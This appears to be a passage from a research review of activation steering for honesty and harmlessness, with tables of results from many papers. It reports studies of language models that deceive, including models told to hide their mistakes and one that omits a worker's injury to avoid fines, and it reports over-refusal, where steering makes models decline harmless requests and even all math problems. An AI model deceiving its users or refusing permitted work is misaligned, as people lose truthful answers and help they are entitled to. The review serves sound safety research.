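Later studies also found that steering toward truth can make answers less useful. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found that Llama 2 7B Chat became less informative as the number of steered heads and the steering strength increased. The settings that scored best on multiple-choice questions did not give the best free-text answers, so tuning on multiple choice can make a model too evasive for its users. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), simple vector addition raised the combined score by 13% but made answers less informative,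 a loss that two more elaborate methods avoided. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports gains on two models with little change on a small set of general benchmarks. Both its vectors and its test came from only 81 TruthfulQA questions, so its estimates of the gains are imprecise.

Informativeness scores also depend heavily on the judge. *REAL* (2025), which chooses the heads differently, used GPT-5 mini, which rated Llama 2 7B Chat's steered answers 78% truthful but only 28% informative. The older judge had rated more than 90% of LLaMA-7B's steered answers informative. The difference in models may explain part of this gap, but combined scores from papers with different judges are not comparable.

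### Three ways to steer a model that has orders to lie

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty, which TruthfulQA doesn't measure, by giving Llama-3.3-70B the facts about a mistake it had made and a system prompt telling it to hide them. A judge model given the facts scored each answer from 0 (confident deception) to 100 (full disclosure).

They took their vector from a classifier. Its direction was close to the mean difference in Llama (an average cosine similarity of 0.94) but less close in the second model they tested, Qwen3.6-27B (0.80). The classifier also supplies a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, so gated steering can correct only the tokens on the dishonest side.

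All three of their methods use ρ, the position of a token's activation along the honesty direction. An activation with ρ below the boundary m counts as dishonest.

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token: ρ′ = ρ + α × (gap between the honest and dishonest averages).
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) acts only if ρ < m. It moves the token to a fixed target: ρ′ = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest examples.
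- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also acts only if ρ < m. It moves the token in proportion to its distance from the boundary: ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ).

In an invented example, the boundary is at 0, the dishonest average is at −2 and the honest average is at 2, so the gap between the averages is 4. The standard deviation is 0.25, and a dishonest token is at −1. For Llama, Herbster and colleagues chose strengths of 4 for uniform steering, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. At these strengths, uniform steering moves the token to −1 + 4 × 4 = 15, StTP moves it to 2 + 36 × 0.25 = 11, and StMP moves it to −1 + 2 × 4 × 1 = 7. At a strength of 1, StMP would move the token to 1, its mirror image across the boundary, so a strength of 4 moves it well past that point.

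The methods differ more on tokens that need little or no correction:

| Token (invented data) | Before | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dishonest | −1 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Neutral, just below the boundary | −0.1 | 15.9 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Honest | 1 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

StTP leaves the honest token alone but throws the neutral one a long way, while StMP only nudges it.

### Honesty regained, knowledge lost

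Herbster and colleagues tried steering at each of Llama's 80 layers. Honesty peaked sharply around layer 26, and very early and very late layers responded poorly. They chose the setting with the highest honesty among those that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, then used it to run capability tests. One was AlpacaEval, in which a judge chooses between the steered model's answer and the unsteered model's, so a 50% win rate means no loss.

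| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU points lost | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | – |
| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | – |
| Dishonest prompt, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 13 | 9% |
| Dishonest prompt, StTP | 77 | 87 | 16 | 9% |
| Dishonest prompt, StMP | 62 | 89 | 3 | 42% |

The dishonest prompt lowered honesty by 69 points. StTP restored 53 of them, more than any other method, but also lowered MMLU scores the most. Uniform steering was about as good at restoring honesty, since the difference between its score of 75 and StTP's 77 is well within the margin of error. StMP was clearly weaker, restoring only 38 points, but it lowered MMLU scores by a fifth as much as StTP.

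The coherence scores barely reflect how much steering worsens the model's answers. Uniformly steered text scores 89 and reads nearly as well as normal text, but the judge preferred the unsteered model's answer about nine times out of ten.

StMP's advantage may be smaller than the table shows, because the table compares methods at different levels of honesty. If uniform steering were weak enough to score 62, it would probably lose fewer than 13 points. It might still lose more than StMP, judging by a separate test in which Herbster and colleagues steered the model away from toxic language. Uniform steering had a win rate of 37% even at the weakest strength they tried, while StMP stayed between 49% and 53% over its whole range.

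StMP might also have restored more honesty at a higher steering strength. Herbster and colleagues chose a strength of 4 for StMP and 36 for StTP, the highest they tested for each, so they may have missed better settings above those values. But they seem to have chosen the settings using the same 112 prompts on which they reported honesty, which would slightly inflate all three scores.

### Why ordinary questions looked dishonest

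StTP had a 16-point loss even though it leaves honest tokens alone. Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss to where Llama's activations fall on ordinary text. The classifier learned its boundary from answers that either admit a mistake or cover one up. Ordinary text, such as an answer about photosynthesis, does neither, and its activations in Llama lay close to the boundary or below it. StTP therefore classified many of them as dishonest and moved them all the way to its target. StMP also classified them as dishonest, but its correction shrinks to zero near the boundary.

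On Qwen3.6-27B, honesty steering with StTP lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. StTP raised honesty from 31 to 66, while StMP raised it to 54 and uniform steering to 80. Coherence stayed at 92 or above for all three. This fits the explanation, because a better-placed boundary would spare ordinary text from steering, but the two models differ in many other ways. A more direct test would lower the boundary in Llama until it excluded ordinary text, then check whether the MMLU loss disappeared and how much of the honesty gain was lost too. Herbster and colleagues list where to place the boundary as an open question. They estimate about a 40% chance that their method can run permanently without new calibration for each deployment.

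The same methods did less damage when steering toward compassion, which is easier to separate because activations for compassionate and dismissive answers barely overlap. Herbster and colleagues first told Llama to be dismissive toward people in distress, which lowered its compassion score from 81 to 25. Uniform steering then raised the score to 78 but lowered MMLU by 7 points. StTP raised the compassion score to 75 and lowered MMLU by 4 points, and StMP raised it to 71 with almost no MMLU loss. On Qwen, StMP achieved a higher compassion score than uniform steering, 78 to 71. At higher strength, uniform steering nearly tripled the length of Llama's answers, to about 1,000 tokens, and lowered its MMLU score below chance.

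Steering toward honesty may therefore reduce capability or coherence more than steering toward most other traits, at least in Llama. Whether a sentence is honest depends on the user's question and the information stored in the model, whereas dismissiveness is usually apparent from the sentence alone.

### Steering the prompt or only the answer

All the results so far come from steering every token, including those of the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the answer, most of the honesty gain disappeared:

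| Honesty on Llama-3.3-70B | Every token | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75 | 38 |
| StTP | 77 | 42 |
| StMP | 62 | 42 |

Without steering, the score was 24. Qwen showed the same pattern, with the score under uniform steering falling from 80 to 45. Herbster and colleagues suspect that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to lie before the model starts to answer. If so, the model looks more honest partly because it no longer processes its instructions properly. That is useful against a malicious system prompt, but it could also weaken legitimate instructions, which might help explain why AlpacaEval scores dropped so much. The benchmark scores come from steering every token, so they don't show whether steering only the answer would have lowered them less.

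### When nobody told the model to lie

A deployed model is more likely to deceive because it has a reason to than because its operator ordered it to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* covers the first case with Llama-3.1-70B. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting the incident would bring heavy fines. A user then asks the model, which has not been told to lie, whether a guard failure caused an injury.

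The unsteered model often omitted information in such scenarios but rarely made it up. The table shows a judge's score from 0 to 100 for deception by omission, followed by the answers' coherence. The vectors came from cases of omission with or without an instruction to deceive. A negative strength steers away from omission.

| Source of the vector | No steering | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
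| Instructed, last token of the prompt | 50 / 100 | 26 / 99 | 17 / 99 | 14 / 97 |
| Instructed, tokens of the response | 50 / 100 | 32 / 100 | 26 / 99 | 61 / 92 |
| Uninstructed, last token of the prompt | 50 / 100 | 26 / 100 | 14 / 100 | 23 / 99 |
| Uninstructed, tokens of the response | 50 / 100 | 37 / 99 | 55 / 82 | 75 / 56 |

At a strength of −1, the better vectors removed two thirds or more of the omission with no visible loss of coherence. Random vectors at the same strength left the score between 45 and 60. Vectors made from instructed deception also worked on uninstructed deception. This is encouraging because instructed examples are much easier to collect.

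With three of the four vectors, however, steering harder away from deception eventually made the answers more deceptive. The worst vector raised the deception score from 50 to 75 while coherence collapsed. The scoring may account for part of this increase, since a garbled answer also fails to mention the injury. Either way, someone who sees too little honesty at a strength of −1 and steers harder could get worse answers.

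The coherence scores are probably too high as well. The study's author graded 120 answers by hand. For those with a coherence score below 90, the author's grades averaged 24 and the judge's averaged 50. The judge also missed milder damage. Answers steered at a strength of −1 with the anti-fabrication vector from the prompt's last token still scored 100 for coherence, although the same vector raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by half.

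### Longer conversations

Herbster and colleagues tested whether damage builds up over a conversation by running 20 five-turn conversations with Llama. In each one, a user pressed the model about a failure it had instructions to hide, asking about a different part of the failure each turn. Some scenarios were technical, such as a secret key published by accident, and others came from real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

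All three methods kept the model honest over the five turns, and coherence stayed close to that of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. Uniform steering made the model repeat itself most across turns. StTP came next, and StMP hardly differed from the unsteered model. With every method, fewer than 5% of the four-word sequences within a single answer were repeats.

Uniform compassion steering made the model progressively less coherent over ten-turn conversations, and the share of repeated sequences within an answer grew from about 4% to 18%. A vector that seems to do no damage on single questions may therefore be a poor choice for a chatbot. The honesty conversations were only half as long, so a similar decline could appear in longer ones.

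### Does the honesty carry over?

Herbster and colleagues next applied the same honesty vector to four settings they had not used to make it. They report no capability or coherence scores for these settings.

| Setting, with Llama-3.3-70B | Measure | No steering | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Model fine-tuned on risky financial advice | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
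| Among Us | Games won by the honest players | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |

On MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, uniform steering reached 77.1%, so gating made little difference to honesty. All three methods raised Qwen's score from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%. StTP cut Llama's rate of dishonesty by about 60%, whereas steering cut it by only about 15% in a comparison of honesty techniques by researchers at Anthropic. Herbster and colleagues attribute their larger reduction to more specific examples and a search over layers. The way steering strength is distributed across layers may matter too. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, varied the strength along a bell curve, which raised MASK scores above both no steering and single-layer steering in six of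 seven models.

Ren and colleagues define the MASK score as the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers count toward it as much as honest ones. They found no model that was openly honest more than 46% of the time, which suggests that the unsteered score of 53.6% already includes evasions. Part of the gain from steering could also come from evasion.

The honesty vector taken from the original Llama model still increased honesty after fine-tuning changed the weights. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made the model less honest and raised its rate of harmful or misaligned answers to unrelated questions from zero to 41%. Applying the vector made the model more honest than it was before fine-tuning, but it still gave misaligned answers 21% to 24% of the time.

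In Among Us, impostors win by lying to the other players. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors, who then lost far more often. Steering could also make impostors lose by making them play worse, so the researchers left out uniform steering and argued that the gated methods cause no measurable loss of capability. Their own benchmarks contradict this for StTP on this model, which lost 16 MMLU points and won 9% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Some of the rise in losses to 95% could therefore come from the impostors being less competent. StMP's 80% is better evidence that honesty made the impostors lose.

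In AuditBench, an AI investigator tries to find behaviours that developers have trained models to hide. With the new vector, the investigator found about twice as many hidden behaviours as it did without steering. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, it had found slightly fewer than without steering, so the choice of vector matters. Damage to capability matters less in an audit than in a product, because an auditor can discard broken answers and ask again, and customers never use the steered model.

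## What harmlessness steering gains and what it costs

Engineers steer models toward harmlessness in two main ways. Adding a refusal vector makes a model decline more requests. When they instead subtract the vector for a harmful trait, such as malice or prejudice, the model still answers, but what it writes changes.

The main drawback of refusal steering is over-refusal, while suppressing a trait too strongly is more likely to degrade the text itself. Writing fiction or history sometimes requires that trait, so a novelist who asks for a villain's threats might get a bland, polite speech. Stronger suppression can make the text incoherent.

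### When a model refuses more of everything

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, measured both sides of refusal steering in two chat models. They built a refusal vector by contrasting refusals of harmful requests with answers that complied. They then gave each model 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones on sensitive topics, and sorted the answers to the harmless requests into full answers, partial answers and refusals. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

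| Number of requests | Qwen2.5-7B | With refusal vector | Llama-3.1-8B | With refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not refused | 104 | 45 | 81 | 49 |
| Harmless, answered in full | 179 | 122 | 139 | 124 |
| Harmless, answered in part | 124 | 159 | 41 | 41 |
| Harmless, refused | 15 | 37 | 138 | 153 |

On Qwen, steering prevented 59 harmful answers, but the model also gave 57 fewer full answers to harmless requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 22, so most of those 57 requests would still have got a partial answer. On Llama, steering prevented 32 harmful answers and the model gave 15 fewer full answers to harmless requests, all of which became refusals. Llama lost fewer full answers for each harmful one prevented, but it was already refusing 43% of the harmless requests before steering.

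These counts don't show whether steering is worthwhile, because few services receive equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. An engineer can estimate the net gain on Qwen like this:

net gain = (harmful requests × 0.184 × value of stopping one) − (sensitive harmless requests × 0.179 × cost of losing one full answer)

The two decimals show how much steering lowered Qwen's rates of harmful compliance and full answers. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 500 are harmless but touch on sensitive topics. Steering would stop about 18 harmful answers and lose about 90 full answers, 35 of them to outright refusals. It is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful answer matters more than losing five full ones. With Llama's figures, steering would stop 10 harmful answers and lose 24 full ones on the same traffic, or between two and three for each harmful answer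 stopped.

This calculation leaves out the other 9,400 requests. If the vector made the model refuse 1% of them, that would add 94 refusals and roughly double the number caused by steering. A test for over-refusal therefore needs ordinary requests as well as ones that sound dangerous.

There may also be no gain to set against the cost. In Raj's free-text tests, steering toward refusal didn't make the models refuse more.

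### Where extra strength stops helping

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2-9B at four strengths and gave it 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts each time. This is what happened with a vector built from general safety refusals:

| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct decisions out of 200 |
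|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 25 | 170 |
| 30 | 97 | 59 | 138 |
| 60 | 100 | 99 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 30 prevented two more harmful answers but caused 34 more refusals of harmless prompts. At 100, the model refused every prompt, so it would get a perfect score if only harmful prompts were counted.

The comparison with the unsteered model is less reliable. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. Against that baseline, weak steering toward refusal would have cut over-refusal from 50% to 25%, but it shouldn't reduce over-refusal at all. They may have generated or graded answers differently when choosing the prompts, so it is safer to compare the four strengths with one another.

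A repeat of the test used vectors for ten other kinds of refusal, such as declining to give professional advice or saying that a request is incomplete. Many of these vectors pointed in different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but all raised both kinds of refusal as steering strength increased. The choice of vector mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Vectors from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety vectors produced answers about harm or illegality.

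Some vectors needed more strength than others. At a strength of 30, the model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the vector. But with the three vectors tied at 38%, it also refused fewer harmful prompts (91% to 95%) than with the vector at 82% (98%), so part of this variation may only reflect how far each vector had moved the model along the same trade-off. A different refusal vector is therefore unlikely to solve over-refusal as long as the engineer adds it to every request. Conditional methods try to avoid over-refusal by steering only when a request looks harmful.

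Strong refusal steering can also reduce capability, as it did with the harmlessness vectors that Wolf and colleagues tested. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same pattern for two autoencoder features linked to refusal. Amplifying them more strongly made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones, and lowered its benchmark scores. One feature preserved benchmark scores better than the other for the same gain in refusals, so the choice of steering direction may affect capability more than it affects over-refusal.

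### Steering against over-refusal

An engineer whose model refuses too much can also steer it toward compliance. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether this reduces over-refusal without changing anything else, a property they call specificity. They divide it into three parts:

- General specificity means that fluency, knowledge and mathematics stay intact.
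- Control specificity means that the model still refuses plainly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that it still does so when the requests come with jailbreaks.

They tried five ways of building the vector on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To protect refusals of harmful requests, they included examples of such refusals among the behaviour to encourage, or removed the part of the vector that overlapped with genuine refusal. They chose strengths that gave the best balance between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The mean-difference vector gave these results, as percentages before and after steering:

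| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering fixed much of the over-refusal and mostly kept refusals of plain harmful requests, although Llama-3.2-3B lost 8 points on those requests. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models, and the other four kinds of vector weakened it too. Benchmark scores can therefore stay stable while safeguards weaken.

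Goyal and Daumé III attribute the loss to how the models represent requests. A jailbreak moves the activations for a harmful request toward those for harmless requests, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with the jailbroken one. Training the vector to preserve refusals of harmful requests didn't prevent this, and their results were similar without that training.

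They conclude that steering largely preserved general abilities, because only one method on one model caused a statistically significant loss. That method, which trains a vector directly to make compliant answers more likely, lowered Qwen's scores by 29 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B's 7-point fall on MMLU, measured on 500 questions, wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real loss of that size, which would be large enough to matter.

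### Subtracting a harmful trait

In principle, steering can suppress a trait without changing how readily the model refuses requests. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. These are steering vectors for character traits such as "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. An engineer can subtract one from the model's activations while it runs, or use it during fine-tuning.

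Subtracting a trait's vector can work well on a model that shows little of the trait to begin with. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors at one layer of three chat models, whose trait scores started between 4% and 34%. At a coefficient of 3, the highest they tried, every score was below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% in five of six combinations of model and trait, but fell to 40% with the hallucination vector on Llama-3.1-8B.

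Suppressing a trait can also remove something useful that overlaps with it. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, each phrased as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector at every layer, with a coefficient of 2, brought hallucination back to its original level, but it also cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores.

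They had expected such a conflict because true but unfamiliar facts resemble invented ones in that the model's earlier training supports neither. A vector that makes the model less likely to invent things may therefore also make it less likely to report things it has only just learned. Random noise would less naturally explain such a large loss on exactly the facts that resemble hallucinations.

### Adding the trait during training

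The same researchers instead recommend preventative steering, in which they add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment.

Steering a model toward a harmful trait during training can keep it from learning that trait. Suppose training on a set of texts would normally adjust a model's weights until its activations moved 3 units toward "evil". If an engineer adds those 3 units with a steering vector during training, the model already matches the texts in that respect, so training should change the weights little in that direction. Once the engineer removes the vector, the model should be close to its original level of the trait.

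In the experiment with new facts, preventative steering with a coefficient of 1.25 also returned hallucination to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79%, more than twice as high as with subtraction, and the MMLU score hardly changed. Training-time steering can therefore avoid much of the damage, but it can't replace steering a finished model, because it requires a training run and the engineer has to know which trait the model might learn from the data.

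The original announcement said that preventative steering caused little or no loss of capability on MMLU, but a reader disputed this. The reader estimated that steering with the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 1 reduced the trait from about 90% to about 50% and lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to about 50%. That would be a substantial loss of capability for removing less than half of the trait.

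Another reader suspected that the method would do more harm when the training data had nothing wrong with them. One of the researchers replied with a preliminary experiment that used correct medical answers and the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 3:

| Model | MMLU | Medical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 72.3 | 4% |

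Steering did no visible harm here, and the steered model kept the 3.6 points that ordinary fine-tuning lost, but one preliminary comparison is not enough to tell whether that advantage is real. In later tests, Chen and Arditi also found almost no MMLU loss on harmless data. These results don't address the first reader's objection, which concerned data that do teach the trait. An engineer using preventative steering on suspect data should measure MMLU after training on that data rather than rely on results from harmless data.

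### MMLU held steady while refusals moved

Tang and colleagues checked preventative steering for a different problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching persona vector at coefficients from 0 to 3. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient changed, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. The share of harmful requests that the models answered, measured with a benchmark called HarmBench, changed much more:

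| Model | Sycophancy data, coefficient 0 → 3 | Hallucination data, coefficient 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering with the hallucination vector affected refusal more than hallucination. All three models became far less willing to help with harmful requests, but their hallucination scores stayed at 70% or more. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage rather than made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning.

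The effect of the sycophancy vector depended on the test. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result didn't change, the score on a second benchmark, where lower is safer, improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe prompts on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or no different.

Even the large improvements need further checking, because all three safety tests used unsafe prompts and didn't measure whether the models also started refusing harmless ones. Each result also comes from a single training run.

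### Reducing bias and moving something else

Researchers have also tried to steer models away from prejudice. In an early example, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) amplified or suppressed 29 autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU scores stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 for every feature and fell sharply outside that range. This suggested that steering has a usable range, though the units are specific to that study.

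Within that range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives and balance to a strength of 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%. Others had unexpected effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature can respond to text about bias without making the model less biased, so its label is a poor guide to the effects of steering with it.

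Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested such side effects more systematically. They steered three small models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or increase harmful answers. They then used 17 datasets to measure the intended behaviours and others, including reasoning, sycophancy, moral judgment and political views. The bias and hallucination results are more useful here because the harmfulness steering aimed to make the models less safe.

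Entanglement measures the side effects of steering as the root-mean-square change in scores across the datasets outside the target. If steering changes four other scores by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √((9 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4) = 2.5. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes an accidental improvement count as much as damage of the same size.

Dividing the improvement in the target behaviour by entanglement gives a rough measure of how selective each method is:

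| Method | Bias: Gemma-2-2B | Bias: Llama-3.1-8B | Bias: Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination: Gemma | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mean-difference direction (DIM) | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Remove it and set a new reference level (ACE) | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Add a mean-difference vector (CAA) | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
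| Add the main direction of variation at one layer (PCA) | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Zou and colleagues' method, at several layers (LAT) | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means steering made the target behaviour worse. For bias, DIM was the most consistent. LAT had higher ratios on two models, but it reduced bias only slightly, and a method that does very little can still have a high ratio. For hallucination, no method was reliable across all three models, and the best ratio, 1.71, was well below most of the bias results.

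Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgments, so a reasoning test would have missed most of these changes. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing one form of bias could make another worse.

Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, steering was sometimes more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Checking KL divergence on unrelated prompts is therefore a quick way to rule out some bad settings before running a larger set of safety tests.

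### How reassuring is a change of under 5%?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested whether steering damages general knowledge, using MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. It steered six models toward and away from three behaviours: a preference for immediate rewards, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness as an AI. The paper describes the largest changes as typically below 5%, and most of them were:

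| Model | Unsteered MMLU | Largest MMLU change, in points | Unsteered TriviaQA | Largest TriviaQA change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 8.5 | 47.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 3.2 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 1.5 | 64.2 | 0.0 |

However, several of the small changes are weak evidence that steering preserves capability. Gemma's MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly detect a loss. For four models, TriviaQA accuracy in all six steered conditions matched the unsteered accuracy to one decimal place. Steering that strongly affects behaviour would normally change at least a few answers, so it may not have taken effect in that test.

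Qwen2.5 7B's score rose by 12.3 points from a suspiciously low 46.1% without steering. Tang and colleagues measured about 70% for fine-tuned versions of the same model, so some of the apparent gain may reflect how the test extracted or graded answers.

The results for Llama 2 7B are more worrying. All six steered conditions lowered both its MMLU score, by 3.6 to 8.5 points, and its TriviaQA score. The steering was no stronger than in the paper's safety experiments, so at least in this model, part of the change in behaviour came with a loss of knowledge.

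The same study found that over-refusal can appear even when nobody is trying to increase refusals. In the Qwen models, steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply raised their refusal rate on harmless requests, while steering toward self-awareness lowered it. The first vector points partly in the same direction as refusal, and the second partly in the opposite direction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later found that they could remove much of a vector's effect on safety while largely keeping its intended effect.

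## Steering methods designed to do less damage

Uniform steering adds the refusal vector at the same strength to a question about wrapping a present as to a request for bomb-making instructions. Most attempts to reduce the damage either hold back steering when it isn't needed or change it so that it disturbs less of what the model has computed. StTP and StMP, the gated methods from the honesty experiments, do the first, and steering only a few attention heads does the second. An older method keeps the steering and trains the model to withstand it.

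### Refusing only when a request looks harmful

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to make the model refuse and another to decide when it should. They call the method conditional activation steering (CAST):

h′ = h + f × strength × v

Here v is the refusal vector, and f is 1 when CAST steers and 0 when it doesn't. To set f, CAST projects the activation onto a condition vector made from harmful and harmless prompts, then computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the condition vector lies along the first axis, the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, f becomes 1 and stays 1 for the rest of the answer. A search finds the layer, threshold and side that best separate the harmful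 training prompts from the harmless ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks layer 7 and steers if the similarity is below 0.048.

The training prompts were 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and the same number of everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
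|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Conditional activation steering (CAST) applies a refusal vector only when a prompt meets a set condition. Without the condition, the vector increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Even with the condition, CAST refuses some harmless requests. If 100 of a service's 10,000 requests are harmful, Qwen's figures imply that CAST would stop 45 harmful answers and refuse about 218 harmless requests.

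Wrong refusals may also be more common in practice, because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on school-level and competition mathematics, and all three models scored 0%. Without steering, they had solved 79% to 96% of the school-level problems. The paper attributes the drop to the switch, which classed math problems as malicious. A standard test for over-refusal would have missed this, because the models still answered nearly as many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions as they did without steering. An engineer could add math problems to the harmless training examples, but some other kind of text might then trigger the switch.

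### Scaling the push token by token

A switch that is wrong applies the full push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a dial. Their method (DSAS), developed at Apple, blends the original activation with the steered one:

h′ = (1 − g) × h + g × (steered h)

A small classifier at each layer computes g, a value between 0 and 1, for each token. With a mean-difference vector, a token with a g of 0.1 gets a tenth of the usual steering.

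DSAS trains a classifier to tell unwanted text from ordinary text that steering should leave alone. StTP and StMP instead use a boundary between honest and dishonest answers, and in Llama that boundary put much ordinary text on the dishonest side. Training the classifier on ordinary text should make this error less likely. However, the DSAS experiments on language models mainly concern toxic language, which is often easier to recognise from the words alone than dishonesty is.

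For toxicity, setting up both the steering and the classifiers took only 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 ordinary sentences. The researchers then looked for the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. On Qwen2.5-7B, uniform steering with a mean-difference vector cut toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding DSAS cut it to 9.8%. Both methods lowered the MMLU score from 74.2 to 73.0.

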